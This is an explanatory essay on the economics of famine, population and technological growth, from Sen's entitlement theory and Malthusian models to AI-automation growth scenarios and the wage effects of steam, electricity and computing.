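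Suppose that people in some country eat 2,500 kcal a day on average, that anyone below 1,800 is undernourished, and that intakes follow a lognormal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. If the coefficient of variation, which measures how widely intakes vary relative to the average, is 0.31, about 18 percent of people are undernourished. Reducing it to 0.23 lowers that share to about 9 percent without any increase in the food supply.

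Between 2019 and 2022 the world's food supply rose by 38 kcal per person, yet hunger rose sharply, according to the UN. The UK Government blames poverty, conflict, climate change, distribution problems and the growing use of crops for purposes other than food.

### Famine without a shortage

The economist Amartya Sen explained in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) how people can starve when there is food nearby. Whether people can eat depends on their "entitlement", the food they can lawfully obtain by growing it, buying it, or receiving it from relatives or the state. A famine happens when many people's entitlements collapse at once, and a bad harvest is only one possible cause.

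A farm labourer whose daily wage buys 3 kilograms of rice can feed a family that eats 2 kilograms a day. If the price of rice quadruples while wages rise by half, a day's work buys 1.1 kilograms, and the family starves even if the shops have as much rice as before. A farmer who grows rice can do well in the same year.

Sen argued that something like this happened in Bengal in 1943, when two to three million people died. He estimated that the food supply that year was only about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years, and 13 percent above that of 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending and panic buying had driven up the price of rice much faster than rural wages. Critics, including the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda, think the harvest was worse than Sen believed, and they put more blame on the British government for not sending grain. If they are right, Bengal had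 a local food shortage, but the world was not running out of food.

The deadliest famine of the twentieth century, which killed tens of millions of people in China between 1959 and 1961, also partly fits Sen's account. Harvests fell badly, but Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine*, found that death rates were higher in the rural areas that produced more food per person. The government had set grain quotas in advance, based on inflated expectations of the harvest, and took too much from the areas where it expected the most.

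Famine deaths have since fallen sharply. Alex de Waal, who studies famine and war, calculated in *Armed Conflict and the Challenge of Hunger* (2015) that great famines killed an average of 928,000 people a year between 1870 and 1980, and about 75,000 a year after that. The world's population more than tripled between 1870 and 1980 and has kept growing, so each person's risk of dying in a great famine fell even more steeply.

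Technology contributed to the decline in famine. Higher yields made food cheaper, and railways and lorries could bring food to districts whose crops had failed. But de Waal attributes much of the decline to politics, including the end of colonial rule and of regimes willing to let millions starve. Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press had suffered a major famine. If they are right, the decline depends partly on institutions, and better technology would not preserve it if those institutions failed. War can still cause famine even when the world has surplus food. The international body that classifies food crises confirmed famine in part of Sudan in 2024 and in Gaza in 2025, after fighting had blocked supplies in both places. These cases also show a limit of Sen's theory, which deals with what people can lawfully buy or claim and explains less about armies that starve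 civilians on purpose.

### The 2026 fertiliser shock

The 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel tested the food system by disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Gulf countries export oil, natural gas and large amounts of nitrogen fertiliser made from that gas.

*UN's worst-case scenario* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports an explanation by Peter Alexander, a food security researcher at the University of Edinburgh, of how a fertiliser shortage in the Gulf affects food supplies worldwide. Fertiliser trades on a world market, so the shortage raises its price everywhere, including in countries that never bought any from the Gulf. Farmers respond by using less fertiliser, switching to crops that need less of it, or leaving some fields unplanted. Harvests shrink and food prices rise. Rich countries can absorb the increase, but poor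 households already spend much of their income on food and have to eat less.

When a farmer does not buy fertiliser in spring, the harvest is affected months later. In April 2026 Alvaro Lario, the head of the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development, warned that much of the rise in food prices would come over the following six months even if the war ended at once (Cyprus Mail, 2026).

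In the UN's July projections, 510 to 520 million people will be undernourished in 2030, compared with 503 million without the war. Osmonbekov reports that in the worst case, in which oil and gas facilities take years to repair, 522 million would be undernourished, 18.8 million more than without the war. About 10 million of the additional people would be in Asia and 8 million in Africa. Osmonbekov compares the 18.8 million with the death tolls of the Irish and Ukrainian famines, but these people would be undernourished, and most of them would survive.

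Even in the worst case, hunger falls by about a fifth between 2025 and 2030. The war adds less than 4 percent to the number of hungry people, well within the uncertainty in today's estimate. But Qu warned at the launch that the projections may be too low because they do not fully account for recent cuts in aid or a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that disrupts harvests, according to FAO's *SOFI 2026* (2026).

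The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, had looked at acute hunger, which is more severe and develops faster. WFP (2026) estimated in March that almost 45 million more people could become acutely hungry if the war lasted past the middle of the year and oil stayed above $100 a barrel. That would bring the total to about 363 million, above the record of 349 million set after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. There is some reason to take this estimate seriously, because a similar WFP model projected an increase of 47 million from the war in Ukraine and the actual increase was 62 million, although other causes contributed to it.

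The food surplus therefore seems able to withstand a regional war that makes fertiliser expensive, at least for the world as a whole. A shock that ruined harvests on several continents in the same year, such as a large nuclear war, would be much harder to withstand. The world's cereal stocks equal roughly 30 percent of a year's use, enough for less than four months, and China holds about half of them.

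## Economic theory of why population and output grew together

Economists explain the Malthusian trap with a model that goes back to Thomas Robert Malthus. They explain the joint rise of population and income over the past two centuries mostly with models in which new ideas come from people.

### Malthus's model

Malthus set out his argument in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). In the modern version, output (Y) depends on technology (A), the number of people (p) and the amount of land (T):

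Y = A × p^α × T^(1−α)

The exponent α is between 0 and 1, so each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Setting land equal to 1 and dividing by the population gives income per person:

y = A / p^(1−α)

Population responds to income. It grows when income per person is above some level ȳ and shrinks when income is below it, so it settles where income equals ȳ:

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

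Better technology raises the population, but income per person always returns to ȳ, the level at which the population stops growing. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gives one-third as a generous estimate of 1−α, the share of output that goes to landowners. Suppose the share is one-third and a new plough raises A, the level of technology, by 10 percent. At first everyone is 10 percent richer. Then more children survive and the fields get more crowded, so income falls until it is back at ȳ and the population is 1.1³ = 1.33 times its old size.

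The income ȳ at which the population stops growing can be well above starvation level. It is higher where people marry late and have fewer children, so in this model a custom of late marriage can permanently raise living standards, unlike a better tool such as the plough.

*Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) tested the Malthusian model by comparing countries between the years 1 and 1500. Countries with better land and more advanced technology had denser populations but not significantly higher incomes. Income estimates for those centuries are poor, so the test could have missed a modest difference, though probably not a large one.

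The Malthusian model casts doubt on the idea that rising living standards are the normal result of invention. Farming, irrigation and iron tools were among the most important technologies in history, and according to the model they mainly increased the population. Better technology did little for the average person's income for roughly ten thousand years, and has raised it a great deal only in about the last two hundred.

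### Boserup and Simon

Malthus's model does not explain where technology comes from. The Danish economist Ester Boserup argued in *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* (1965) that population pressure drives people to adopt it. Where land is plentiful, farmers can burn a patch of forest, plant it for a year or two, and leave it to regrow for twenty. As the population grows, they have to return to each patch sooner, so they have to weed, plough and manure it, and eventually they harvest the same field every year. Each change produces more food per hectare but usually takes more work per sack of grain, so farmers put it off until they need the food.

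Kremer objects to Boserup's idea that need drives invention, because it implies that people would have put less effort into inventing as they got richer. Over most of history, income and the pace of invention rose together. The objection is a good one against Boserup's idea as a general theory of technology, but it is weaker against her account of farming, which is largely about when people adopt methods they already know.

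Simon's explanation was instead that a larger population has more potential inventors.

Simon's argument works because ideas are non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once without using it up. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) gives the example that a million office workers need a million computers, but someone has to write the code for a spreadsheet program only once.

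Suppose one person in a million has a useful idea each year. A country of 1 million people gets one idea a year and a country of 100 million gets a hundred. If the larger country also makes a hundred times as many ploughs, each person has the same number of ploughs as in the smaller one, but can use all hundred ideas. So a larger population can be richer per person, as long as the benefit of the extra ideas outweighs the disadvantage of having less land per person.

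Simon's theory is about the whole world, or about societies with no outside contact, because ideas cross borders. Belgium is rich because its people and institutions can use technology from everywhere, and it did not have to invent much of it. Kremer gives this spread of ideas as the reason a country's income need not match its population, as in China and India, which had huge populations but were poor for most of the twentieth century. Poverty also wastes potential inventors, so a populous country may produce few ideas. Kremer warns that his own version of the theory leaves out exhaustible resources and any upper limit on technology, and that population growth could lower incomes in a model that included them.

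### Kremer's million-year test

Kremer combined Simon's theory with Malthus's. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, technology improves at a rate proportional to the population:

growth rate of A = g × p

Here g is the research productivity of one person. In the Malthusian model, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Putting the two together gives:

growth rate of p = [g/(1−α)] × p

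The population's growth rate is proportional to its size, so each doubling takes half as long as the last, whereas under exponential growth every doubling takes the same time.

Kremer tested this on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. Across 37 periods, the growth rate was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people, and population size accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth. With that coefficient, population should take about 95 years to grow from 1 billion to 2 billion, another 48 to reach 4 billion, and another 24 to reach 8 billion. By the UN's traditional dates, these doublings took 123, 47 and 48 years, so the formula fits well until the 1970s and badly after that. It has the same form as von Foerster's doomsday equation, but Kremer gave an economic reason for it and explained why it would stop working.

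The early population figures are rough, and those from before 200 BC rest on archaeology and anthropology. The fit also depends heavily on recent centuries, when population was large and grew quickly. But growth rose with population before industrialisation too. By Kremer's figures, population grew by less than 0.00073 percent a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, by 0.037 percent a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073 percent a year from then until 1600. Random errors in the estimates would tend to hide the relationship, because an estimate that is too low makes the growth that follows look too fast.

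Kremer's other test addresses the possibility that technology sped up for some other reason and population followed. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas separated several groups of people, all hunter-gatherers at the time, for around ten thousand years. If more people produce more ideas, the largest regions should have been the most advanced when Europeans arrived.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 (millions) | People per km² |
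|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians had boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles, and Tasmanians had none of these. If population had no effect on technology, the chance of getting this order would be 1 in 120.

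That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because there are only five regions and they differed in more than size. Eurasia also had more domesticable plants and animals, which the geographer Jared Diamond considers decisive. The model also predicts far too few people in the Americas, about 0.06 per square kilometre. Still, the two tests have different weaknesses, and Simon's theory passes both reasonably well.

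The smallest societies also show that technology can go backwards. Tasmanians once made bone tools but lost the ability to. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer thinks such cases matter little for the world as a whole, which is fair for a theory of average growth. But the world's population kept rising while the Flinders Island society disappeared, so no one could have detected the loss from the world total.

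### How economies left the trap

In Kremer's fuller model, people escape the Malthusian trap when technology improves too fast for population growth to hold income down. If land's share of output is one-third, population has to grow three times as fast as technology to keep income per person from rising. Once technology improves by 1.5 percent a year, population would have to grow by 4.5 percent a year, which is faster than births alone can achieve in any large country. Income therefore rises, and at higher incomes people have fewer children, so population growth slows and income rises faster still.

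The economist Oded Galor's unified growth theory puts more weight on education. It tries to explain the trap, the escape and modern growth with one set of causes:

1. A growing population slowly speeds up technological change, and technological change lets the population grow.
2. Change becomes fast enough that schooling pays, because educated workers cope better with new methods.
3. Parents have fewer children and spend more on educating each one.
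4. Educated workers improve technology faster, and slower population growth no longer cancels the gain in income.

The theory fits the broad sequence in Britain and much of Europe. France is harder to explain, because French families were already having fewer children in the late eighteenth century, before mass schooling or much industry. The theory also does not easily explain the recent falls in fertility that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick describe among poorer and less educated women.

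Institutions may have mattered as much as population. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, simulated thousands of years of stagnation followed by a sudden rise in consumption. Arguably the most important cause of the simulated rise was an increase in the share of output that inventors received. If so, the end of stagnation depended on laws and customs that rewarded invention, as well as on the inventions themselves.

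### Growth depends on more and more researchers

Kremer's simple model implies that a larger population makes technology improve at a faster percentage rate, which has not happened since the Second World War. Jones's model fixes this by letting ideas get harder to find. With R researchers, technology improves at this rate:

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

The parameter λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For technology to grow at a steady rate, R^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, then:

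growth rate of A = λn/β

Income per person grows at γn, where n is the population growth rate and γ combines λ and β with the effect of ideas on output. In the long run the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population, so growth in living standards depends on population growth. If n is zero, growth in income per person eventually fades out.

By Jones's rough accounting, however, population growth explains only a small part of recent US growth. Income per person has risen by about 2 percent a year since the 1950s, and population growth contributed 0.3 percentage points of that. A rising share of people doing research contributed 0.7, education 0.5, better use of talent and other resources 0.3, and a larger share of people in paid work 0.2. These other four sources have limits, since people cannot spend their whole lives in school and not everyone can be a researcher. Once they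 run out, growth would fall to about 0.3 percent a year.

That forecast depends on Jones's assumption that γ is one-third. Studies that compare regions within a country give values between 0.7 and 1.3, which would make long-run growth two to four times as fast. The world also has plenty of untapped talent. Fewer than 10 million people work full-time in research, and women were under 12 percent of American inventors in 2016. Jones estimates that bringing China, India and other developing countries fully into research could add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth for a century.

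*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measured how much harder research has become. It defined research productivity as the growth rate of productivity divided by the number of researchers that a country's or industry's research spending could hire. In the US economy, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. At that rate, research productivity halves about every 14 years, so the country has to double its research effort just as often to keep growth steady.

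"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research productivity fell in nearly every field it examined. By the time of the study, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in crop yields fell by about 5 percent a year. It also fell in more than 85 percent of the firms in the sample.

Bloom and colleagues define an idea as an improvement of a fixed percentage, which accounts for part of their finding that ideas are getting harder to find. Adding 1 percent to a large harvest takes more extra grain than adding 1 percent to a small one. They acknowledge this and suggest that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The finding matters just as much to anyone extending past trends, since those trends are exponential. Past growth was steady because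 research expanded rapidly, and given population forecasts, it is hard to see how human researchers alone could sustain that expansion.

### Why past growth benefited people

The theory strengthens the optimists' case because it explains the correlation between technology and human welfare. People produced the ideas, and the ideas made people's work more valuable. About two-thirds of the income in a modern economy goes to workers. Employers and governments also had reason to want a healthy, educated population, because they depended on its labour.

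Workers gain from more valuable work only if they can claim the pay for it. The cotton gin, a machine for cleaning cotton, made the labour of enslaved people in the American South far more profitable, which led to more slavery. Workers must also remain necessary to production. If machines could do both the work and the research, output could grow without making human labour more valuable, and the models of Simon, Kremer and Jones do not imply that people would share in the gains.

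These models also define technology as whatever raises output, so they leave out harmful inventions. Yet weapon designs, like spreadsheet programs, are non-rival, meaning that one person's use does not prevent another's. More inventors will find more harmful inventions as well as more useful ones, and the models cannot be used to predict whether defences against the harmful ones will come first.

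### When machines do the research

AI could reverse the slowdown that Jones expects, because people can build machines much faster than they can raise researchers. Suppose machines do a share m of research tasks. Better ideas raise output, some of the output pays for more machines, and the machines find more ideas. This feedback offsets part of the rising difficulty. In Jones's simplest version, the growth rate of technology becomes:

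growth rate of A = n/(β − m)

If m reaches β, growth no longer has a steady rate but keeps accelerating, and in the equations output becomes infinite on a definite date.

The estimate of β therefore matters enormously. Jones reports values of about 0.2 for computer chips and about 3 for the US economy as a whole. If the human population grows by 1 percent a year, the formula gives:

| Share of research tasks done by machines | Growth of technology if β = 0.2 | Growth of technology if β = 3 |
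|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% a year | 0.33% a year |
| 10% | 10% a year | 0.34% a year |
| 20% | keeps accelerating | 0.36% a year |
| 100% | keeps accelerating | 0.5% a year |

With the higher value of β, even full automation of research adds very little. But the formula assumes that people still make all the goods. If machines do that work too, the economy can build its own workforce, and growth accelerates whatever the value of β. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) likewise finds that enough automation in the production of goods always leads to an explosion in growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) explains why. Because ideas are non-rival, doubling the workforce and everything it uses more than doubles output, and an economy that can turn output into more AI workers can do this repeatedly. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument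 relatively strong because the same models explain past growth fairly well.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates several research sectors in which progress in one can speed up the others, as when better software speeds up chip design. In the simulations, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5 percent of the research in other sectors.

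The main objection is that some tasks will slow down the rest. Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and six years to test. An AI system that designs it in an afternoon shortens the whole process by only a quarter. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call tasks like testing "weak links". They calculate that if machines became infinitely productive at the cognitive work that now earns a third of national income, total output would rise by less than 20 percent, because people would still have to do everything else.

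Jones and Tonetti also simulate the coming decades. In American private business since 1950, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the same tasks. If that continues, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent in 2030 and nears 10 percent in 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3 percent of tasks do, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year.

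These figures are sensitive to the pace of past automation, which Jones and Tonetti estimated by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". If the true pace was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1. Davidson and colleagues respond to the bottleneck objection by arguing that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough. The disagreement is therefore largely about how fast automation will proceed, which past growth rates cannot settle. Jones points out that computers and laboratory instruments have been automating parts of research for a century and US growth has not accelerated, but growth might have slowed without them.

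In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers forward. AI has to improve almost every link in the chain to make the economy much richer, but someone only has to break one to do great damage, for instance by using AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

Another objection is that physical limits prevent any real economy from producing an infinite amount, so the equations must fail at some point, as von Foerster's did. Machines need energy, materials and space. There may also be a best possible technology, in which case growth in Jones's model eventually stops accelerating and the economy grows only by building more machines. But a limit could be very far away. Ten years of growth at 30 percent a year would make the economy nearly 14 times as large, which is still a finite amount.

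### Who would receive the income

Total wages equal output multiplied by the share that goes to workers. Trammell and Korinek reviewed models of full automation and found that output grows much faster while labour's share falls, so wages could rise or fall. If output rises tenfold and labour's share falls from 60 percent to 3 percent, total wages halve. Which happens depends on how strong the returns to scale are, how much production relies on scarce natural resources, and which kinds of work new technology improves.

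In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, the owners of capital receive all the income if machines eventually do every task, but nearly all of it goes to workers if a few essential tasks always need people, because machines make everything else so cheap. Growth rates are almost the same in both cases for several decades before either outcome, so we could not tell from rising output which one was coming.

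Malthus's reasoning could also apply again, with AI workers as the growing population. If a company can run an AI worker for the price of chips and electricity, it will keep adding them until another would bring in no more than it costs to run. A person doing the same job could then earn no more than that cost, which might not buy enough food to live on, even while the economy grew faster than ever before. People who owned shares or land would still have an income. Whether everyone had enough income would depend on how widely ownership was spread and what governments chose to tax and pay out, at a time when workers might have lost much of their bargaining power.

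## How steam, electricity and computing affected people's lives

Growth models describe the long run, so the histories of steam, electricity and computing are a better guide to how long people wait for the gains from new technology and who goes without them. People became much richer over the period in which they adopted these technologies, but each took decades to have much effect on productivity, and some workers lost their livelihoods and never recovered them.

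### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. To find out how much steam contributed to British growth, Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, used growth accounting, which divides the growth in output per worker among its sources. For steam engines in mines and factories, the calculation has two parts:

1. Multiply the growth in steam horsepower per worker by the share of national income that went to the engines' owners.
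2. Work out how much money cheaper steam power saved, as a share of national income, and spread it over the years.

Between 1850 and 1870, for instance, horsepower per worker grew by 5.2 percent a year and the engines earned 1.2 percent of national income, which gives 5.2 × 0.012 = 0.06 percentage points of growth a year. Cheaper power contributed another 0.06. Crafts did a similar calculation for railways and added the results:

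| Period | Engines in mines and factories | Railways | Total contribution to annual growth in output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 points | none | 0.01 points |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Compounded, these figures imply that steam had raised output per worker by only about 1 percent by 1830 and about 23 percent by 1910.

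Steam had so little effect at first because it was expensive. A horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and many mill owners did better with a water wheel. Steam did not supply as much power as water until 1830. Engineers then learned to build boilers that could hold high-pressure steam safely, so engines burned much less coal, and by 1870 the annual cost of a horsepower had fallen to £8. Even then, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, and farms used hardly any.

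Growth accounting cannot show how much slower growth would have been without steam, because people might have built more canals and water wheels instead. Crafts's figures also leave out indirect benefits, such as larger factories and cheaper foreign trade. He thinks these were negligible before 1850 and may have mattered much more afterwards, so including them would probably make the delay look longer.

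The figure for steam is small, but Crafts (2004), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, found that technological change as a whole accounted for all of the acceleration in output per worker. Much of that acceleration came from less famous improvements, and inventors originally designed the main textile machines for other sources of power.

### Electricity

Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s, but American factories gained little from electricity until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer". Pethokoukis (2023) quotes its main passages in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*.

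In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. The machines had to stand where the belts could reach, and factories often had several storeys to keep the machines close to the engine. When owners first bought electric motors, they usually kept the shafts and belts and used a motor to turn them. That saved some fuel, but the factory worked much as before.

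The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. According to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003), factories then no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so builders could put up lighter, single-storey buildings. Managers could also arrange machines in the order the work was done and change one department without stopping the others.

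To get these benefits, a firm usually needed a new building, and abandoning an old one that still worked made no sense. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design the new factories. Cheap power from large regional stations arrived only after about 1914, partly because changes in regulation freed utilities from the control of town governments and let them attract more investment. In 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery. By 1929 they supplied about 78 percent, according to Devine (1983).

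American manufacturers' output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades before the 1920s, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing, which suggests a common cause. The industries that electrified most also tended to get more output from their capital.

David and Wright attribute the surge in productivity to electricity and changes in the labour market together. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and real hourly wages in industry after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer, which suited the new factories. It is therefore hard to say how much of the surge electricity would have produced in a country with cheap labour.

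Households also waited for electricity, some much longer than others. About 3 percent of American homes had electric light in 1900. In the early 1930s most city homes had electricity but only about one farm in ten did, because utilities did not expect rural lines to be profitable. The federal government began lending money for these lines in 1935, and most farms had power within about fifteen years. Roughly 700 million people worldwide still have no electricity.

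### Computing

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour had grown slowly since the early 1970s, even as firms bought more computers.

David wrote his article in response to this puzzle. He pointed out that computing in 1990 was about as old as electric power had been in 1900, counting from the first microprocessors and memory chips. A few years later, the analogy seemed to hold. Growth in American output per hour rose from 1.36 percent a year in 1974–90 to 2.43 percent in 1996–2001, according to estimates by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel that Crafts reproduces. The contribution of computers, software and telecommunications rose from 0.68 percentage points to 1.79, which accounts for the whole increase. But growth had slowed again by the mid-2000s, and it stayed at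 around 1.5 percent a year until the pandemic.

Part of the initial delay came from the expense of making computers useful. A computer's purchase price could be as little as a tenth of its total cost to a business, once training, support and maintenance were included. Firms also had to reorganise their work. Some benefits, such as being able to book a flight in the middle of the night, never appeared in the statistics. But poor measurement cannot explain most of the slowdown, because statisticians were already missing improvements in quality before the 1970s.

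Crafts thinks Solow's puzzle came partly from unrealistic expectations. Even in 1974–90, computing and telecommunications added more to annual growth than steam did in any period he studied.

Large gains took about 80 years to arrive for steam, 40 for electricity and 25 for microprocessors. Extending this series to AI is risky because it has only three entries and the starting dates are somewhat arbitrary. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society largely disagree about how to read such histories. They cite the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from coal production in the 1900s and predicted that technological progress would become infinitely fast by 2025.

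### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels described the poverty of Manchester's workers in the middle of an industrial boom. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, named the period after him and compared output per worker in Britain with the average real wage:

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in the average real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

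While wages lagged, profits rose from about 20 percent of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40 percent in the middle of the nineteenth. Labour's share fell from about 60 percent to about 50 percent.

Wages in some trades moved very differently from the average. Spinning machines made yarn cheap in the 1780s, and the men who wove it into cloth by hand at home prospered. Their high pay gave inventors a reason to perfect the power loom, and their earnings collapsed once the loom spread. In *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, Allen (2021) reports that handloom weavers made up 10 percent of Britain's male workforce in 1820. Meanwhile, real wages rose for builders and for men in cotton mills.

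Lace-making changed in a similar way. A woman working by hand could make five meshes a minute, while the steam-powered machines of the 1850s made 40,000. The price of a square yard fell from 100 shillings to sixpence, a factor of 200. Customers gained enormously. So did the men who ran the machines, who formed a union and earned high wages, but the women who had made lace in their cottages lost their trade.

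A weaver who started work at 20 during the boom of 1800 was 60 by 1840. Wages rose after that, too late to help him much, although his grandchildren benefited.

Industrial towns were also unhealthy places to live. Slides from a 2018 Bank of England event give life expectancy in England and Wales as 41.1 years in the 1810s and 41.2 in the 1860s. Life expectancy rose in London, other towns and the countryside over those fifty years, but the national average hardly changed because so many people moved from the countryside to the towns. In the 1860s a baby born in a large town could expect to live 33 years, compared with 46.5 years in the countryside. The gap narrowed greatly after town councils built sewers and piped in clean water.

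### The dispute over wages

Economic historians disagree about how well workers did during the Industrial Revolution. Allen's wage figures come mainly from Charles Feinstein. Gregory Clark uses a different price index and thinks that wages rose faster than Feinstein calculated and that the economy grew more slowly. If so, workers were the main beneficiaries. Allen replies that Clark's index is worse in some respects and that wage growth pauses even in Clark's figures, though less sharply.

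Another problem is that most wage series record pay per day, and nobody knows how many days people worked. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf avoided this in *Unreal wages?* by collecting the pay of workers hired by the year. They concluded that the older estimates understate workers' incomes during the Industrial Revolution. They also think that early growth came from an "industrious revolution", in which people worked more. If so, people earned some of the extra income by giving up leisure.

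Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that output per worker grew faster than what wages could buy, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true because workers bought a different mix of goods from the one they produced. If a weaver's pay rises by a tenth while cloth gets cheaper and bread gets more expensive, that pay may buy much more cloth but no more bread, even though the employer has not taken a larger share.

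The think tank ITIF (2020) uses Crafts's figures to answer people who cite the Industrial Revolution as a warning about new technology. Between 1770 and 1820, wages rose by 12 percent and output per worker by 16 percent. On this reading, workers gained little because output per worker had grown little. That is a fair reply to the charge that employers kept all the gains, but the average wage still rose by only about 0.2 percent a year for fifty years.

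England's population roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840, which would have pushed wages down in a Malthusian economy. *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) suggests that even slow wage growth may therefore count as a good outcome.

### Why wages caught up

Allen attributes the pause in wages to a shortage of capital. New machines raised the return on investment, so profits rose. Factory owners saved part of those profits and built more factories, railways and houses. By the middle of the century there was enough capital to equip the growing workforce, and wages began to rise along with output. When Allen simulated the same economy without population growth, the pause disappeared.

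The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson give more weight to power and policy in their book *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that a new technology raises wages only if it makes workers more useful, for instance by creating new tasks for them, and if workers have enough bargaining power to claim part of the gain. Neither condition held for the handloom weavers. The power loom replaced them, Parliament had banned unions in 1799 and 1800, and hardly any of them could vote. Later in the nineteenth century, railways and engineering created many new kinds of job, while workers won legal unions, limits on working hours and eventually the vote.

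The timing only partly fits their account. The average wage started rising around 1840, but unions gained secure legal protection only in 1871, and most working men in the towns could not vote until 1867. Political change therefore cannot have started the rise on its own, though it may have helped to sustain it. Railway building fits the timing better, because it grew rapidly in the 1830s and 1840s.

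Allen's model is not strong evidence against Acemoglu and Johnson either. It assumes that workers are paid what an extra worker adds to output, so bargaining has no role, and Allen chose its parameters to match the division of income from 1770 to 1860. The model shows that investment could have produced the pause and the recovery, but a model with unions and factory laws might have fitted equally well.

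Later history supports Acemoglu and Johnson more strongly. American wages rose sharply when immigrant workers largely stopped arriving, and wages and output grew together in the decades after the Second World War, when unions were strong. Output per worker has kept rising since 1973, but Allen finds only a negligible increase in the average income of American employees. Other economists find a larger increase when they use different price indexes or include health insurance and other benefits. Allen attributes the slowdown in income growth mainly to the move from factory jobs to service jobs, many of which pay badly, while Acemoglu and Johnson also blame weaker unions and firms' preference for machines that replace workers.

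### The cotton gin

The American inventor Eli Whitney built his cotton gin in 1793. The variety of cotton that grew well across most of the American South had sticky seeds, and one person needed about a day to clean a pound of it by hand. Even a small gin could clean about 50 pounds a day. Cleaning no longer limited production, so planters could sell as much cotton as they could get people to plant and pick.

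American planters used enslaved people to grow cotton. The crop grew from a few thousand bales in 1790 to about 4 million in 1860, and the number of enslaved people rose from 700,000 to nearly 4 million. Slaveholders and traders forced about a million of them to move from the older states to new cotton lands further south and west, often separating families.

The cotton gin was one of several causes of the growth of American slavery. The enslaved population would have grown without it, since births exceeded deaths. Planters also bred cotton that was easier to pick, and British mills provided much of the demand. But the gin helped slavery spread across a huge area where it might otherwise have remained marginal, and it gave slaveholders a strong reason to defend slavery. Ending slavery took a civil war that killed about 700,000 people.

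The same cotton gave millions of people in Britain and elsewhere cheap, washable clothes. National income statistics count the cotton as output but subtract nothing for the harm to the people planters forced to grow it. A technology can therefore raise average income while making life much worse for a large group, especially one with no legal rights.

### Working horses

In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief expected people to become less important in production, just as horses had when farmers bought tractors. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million by 1960.

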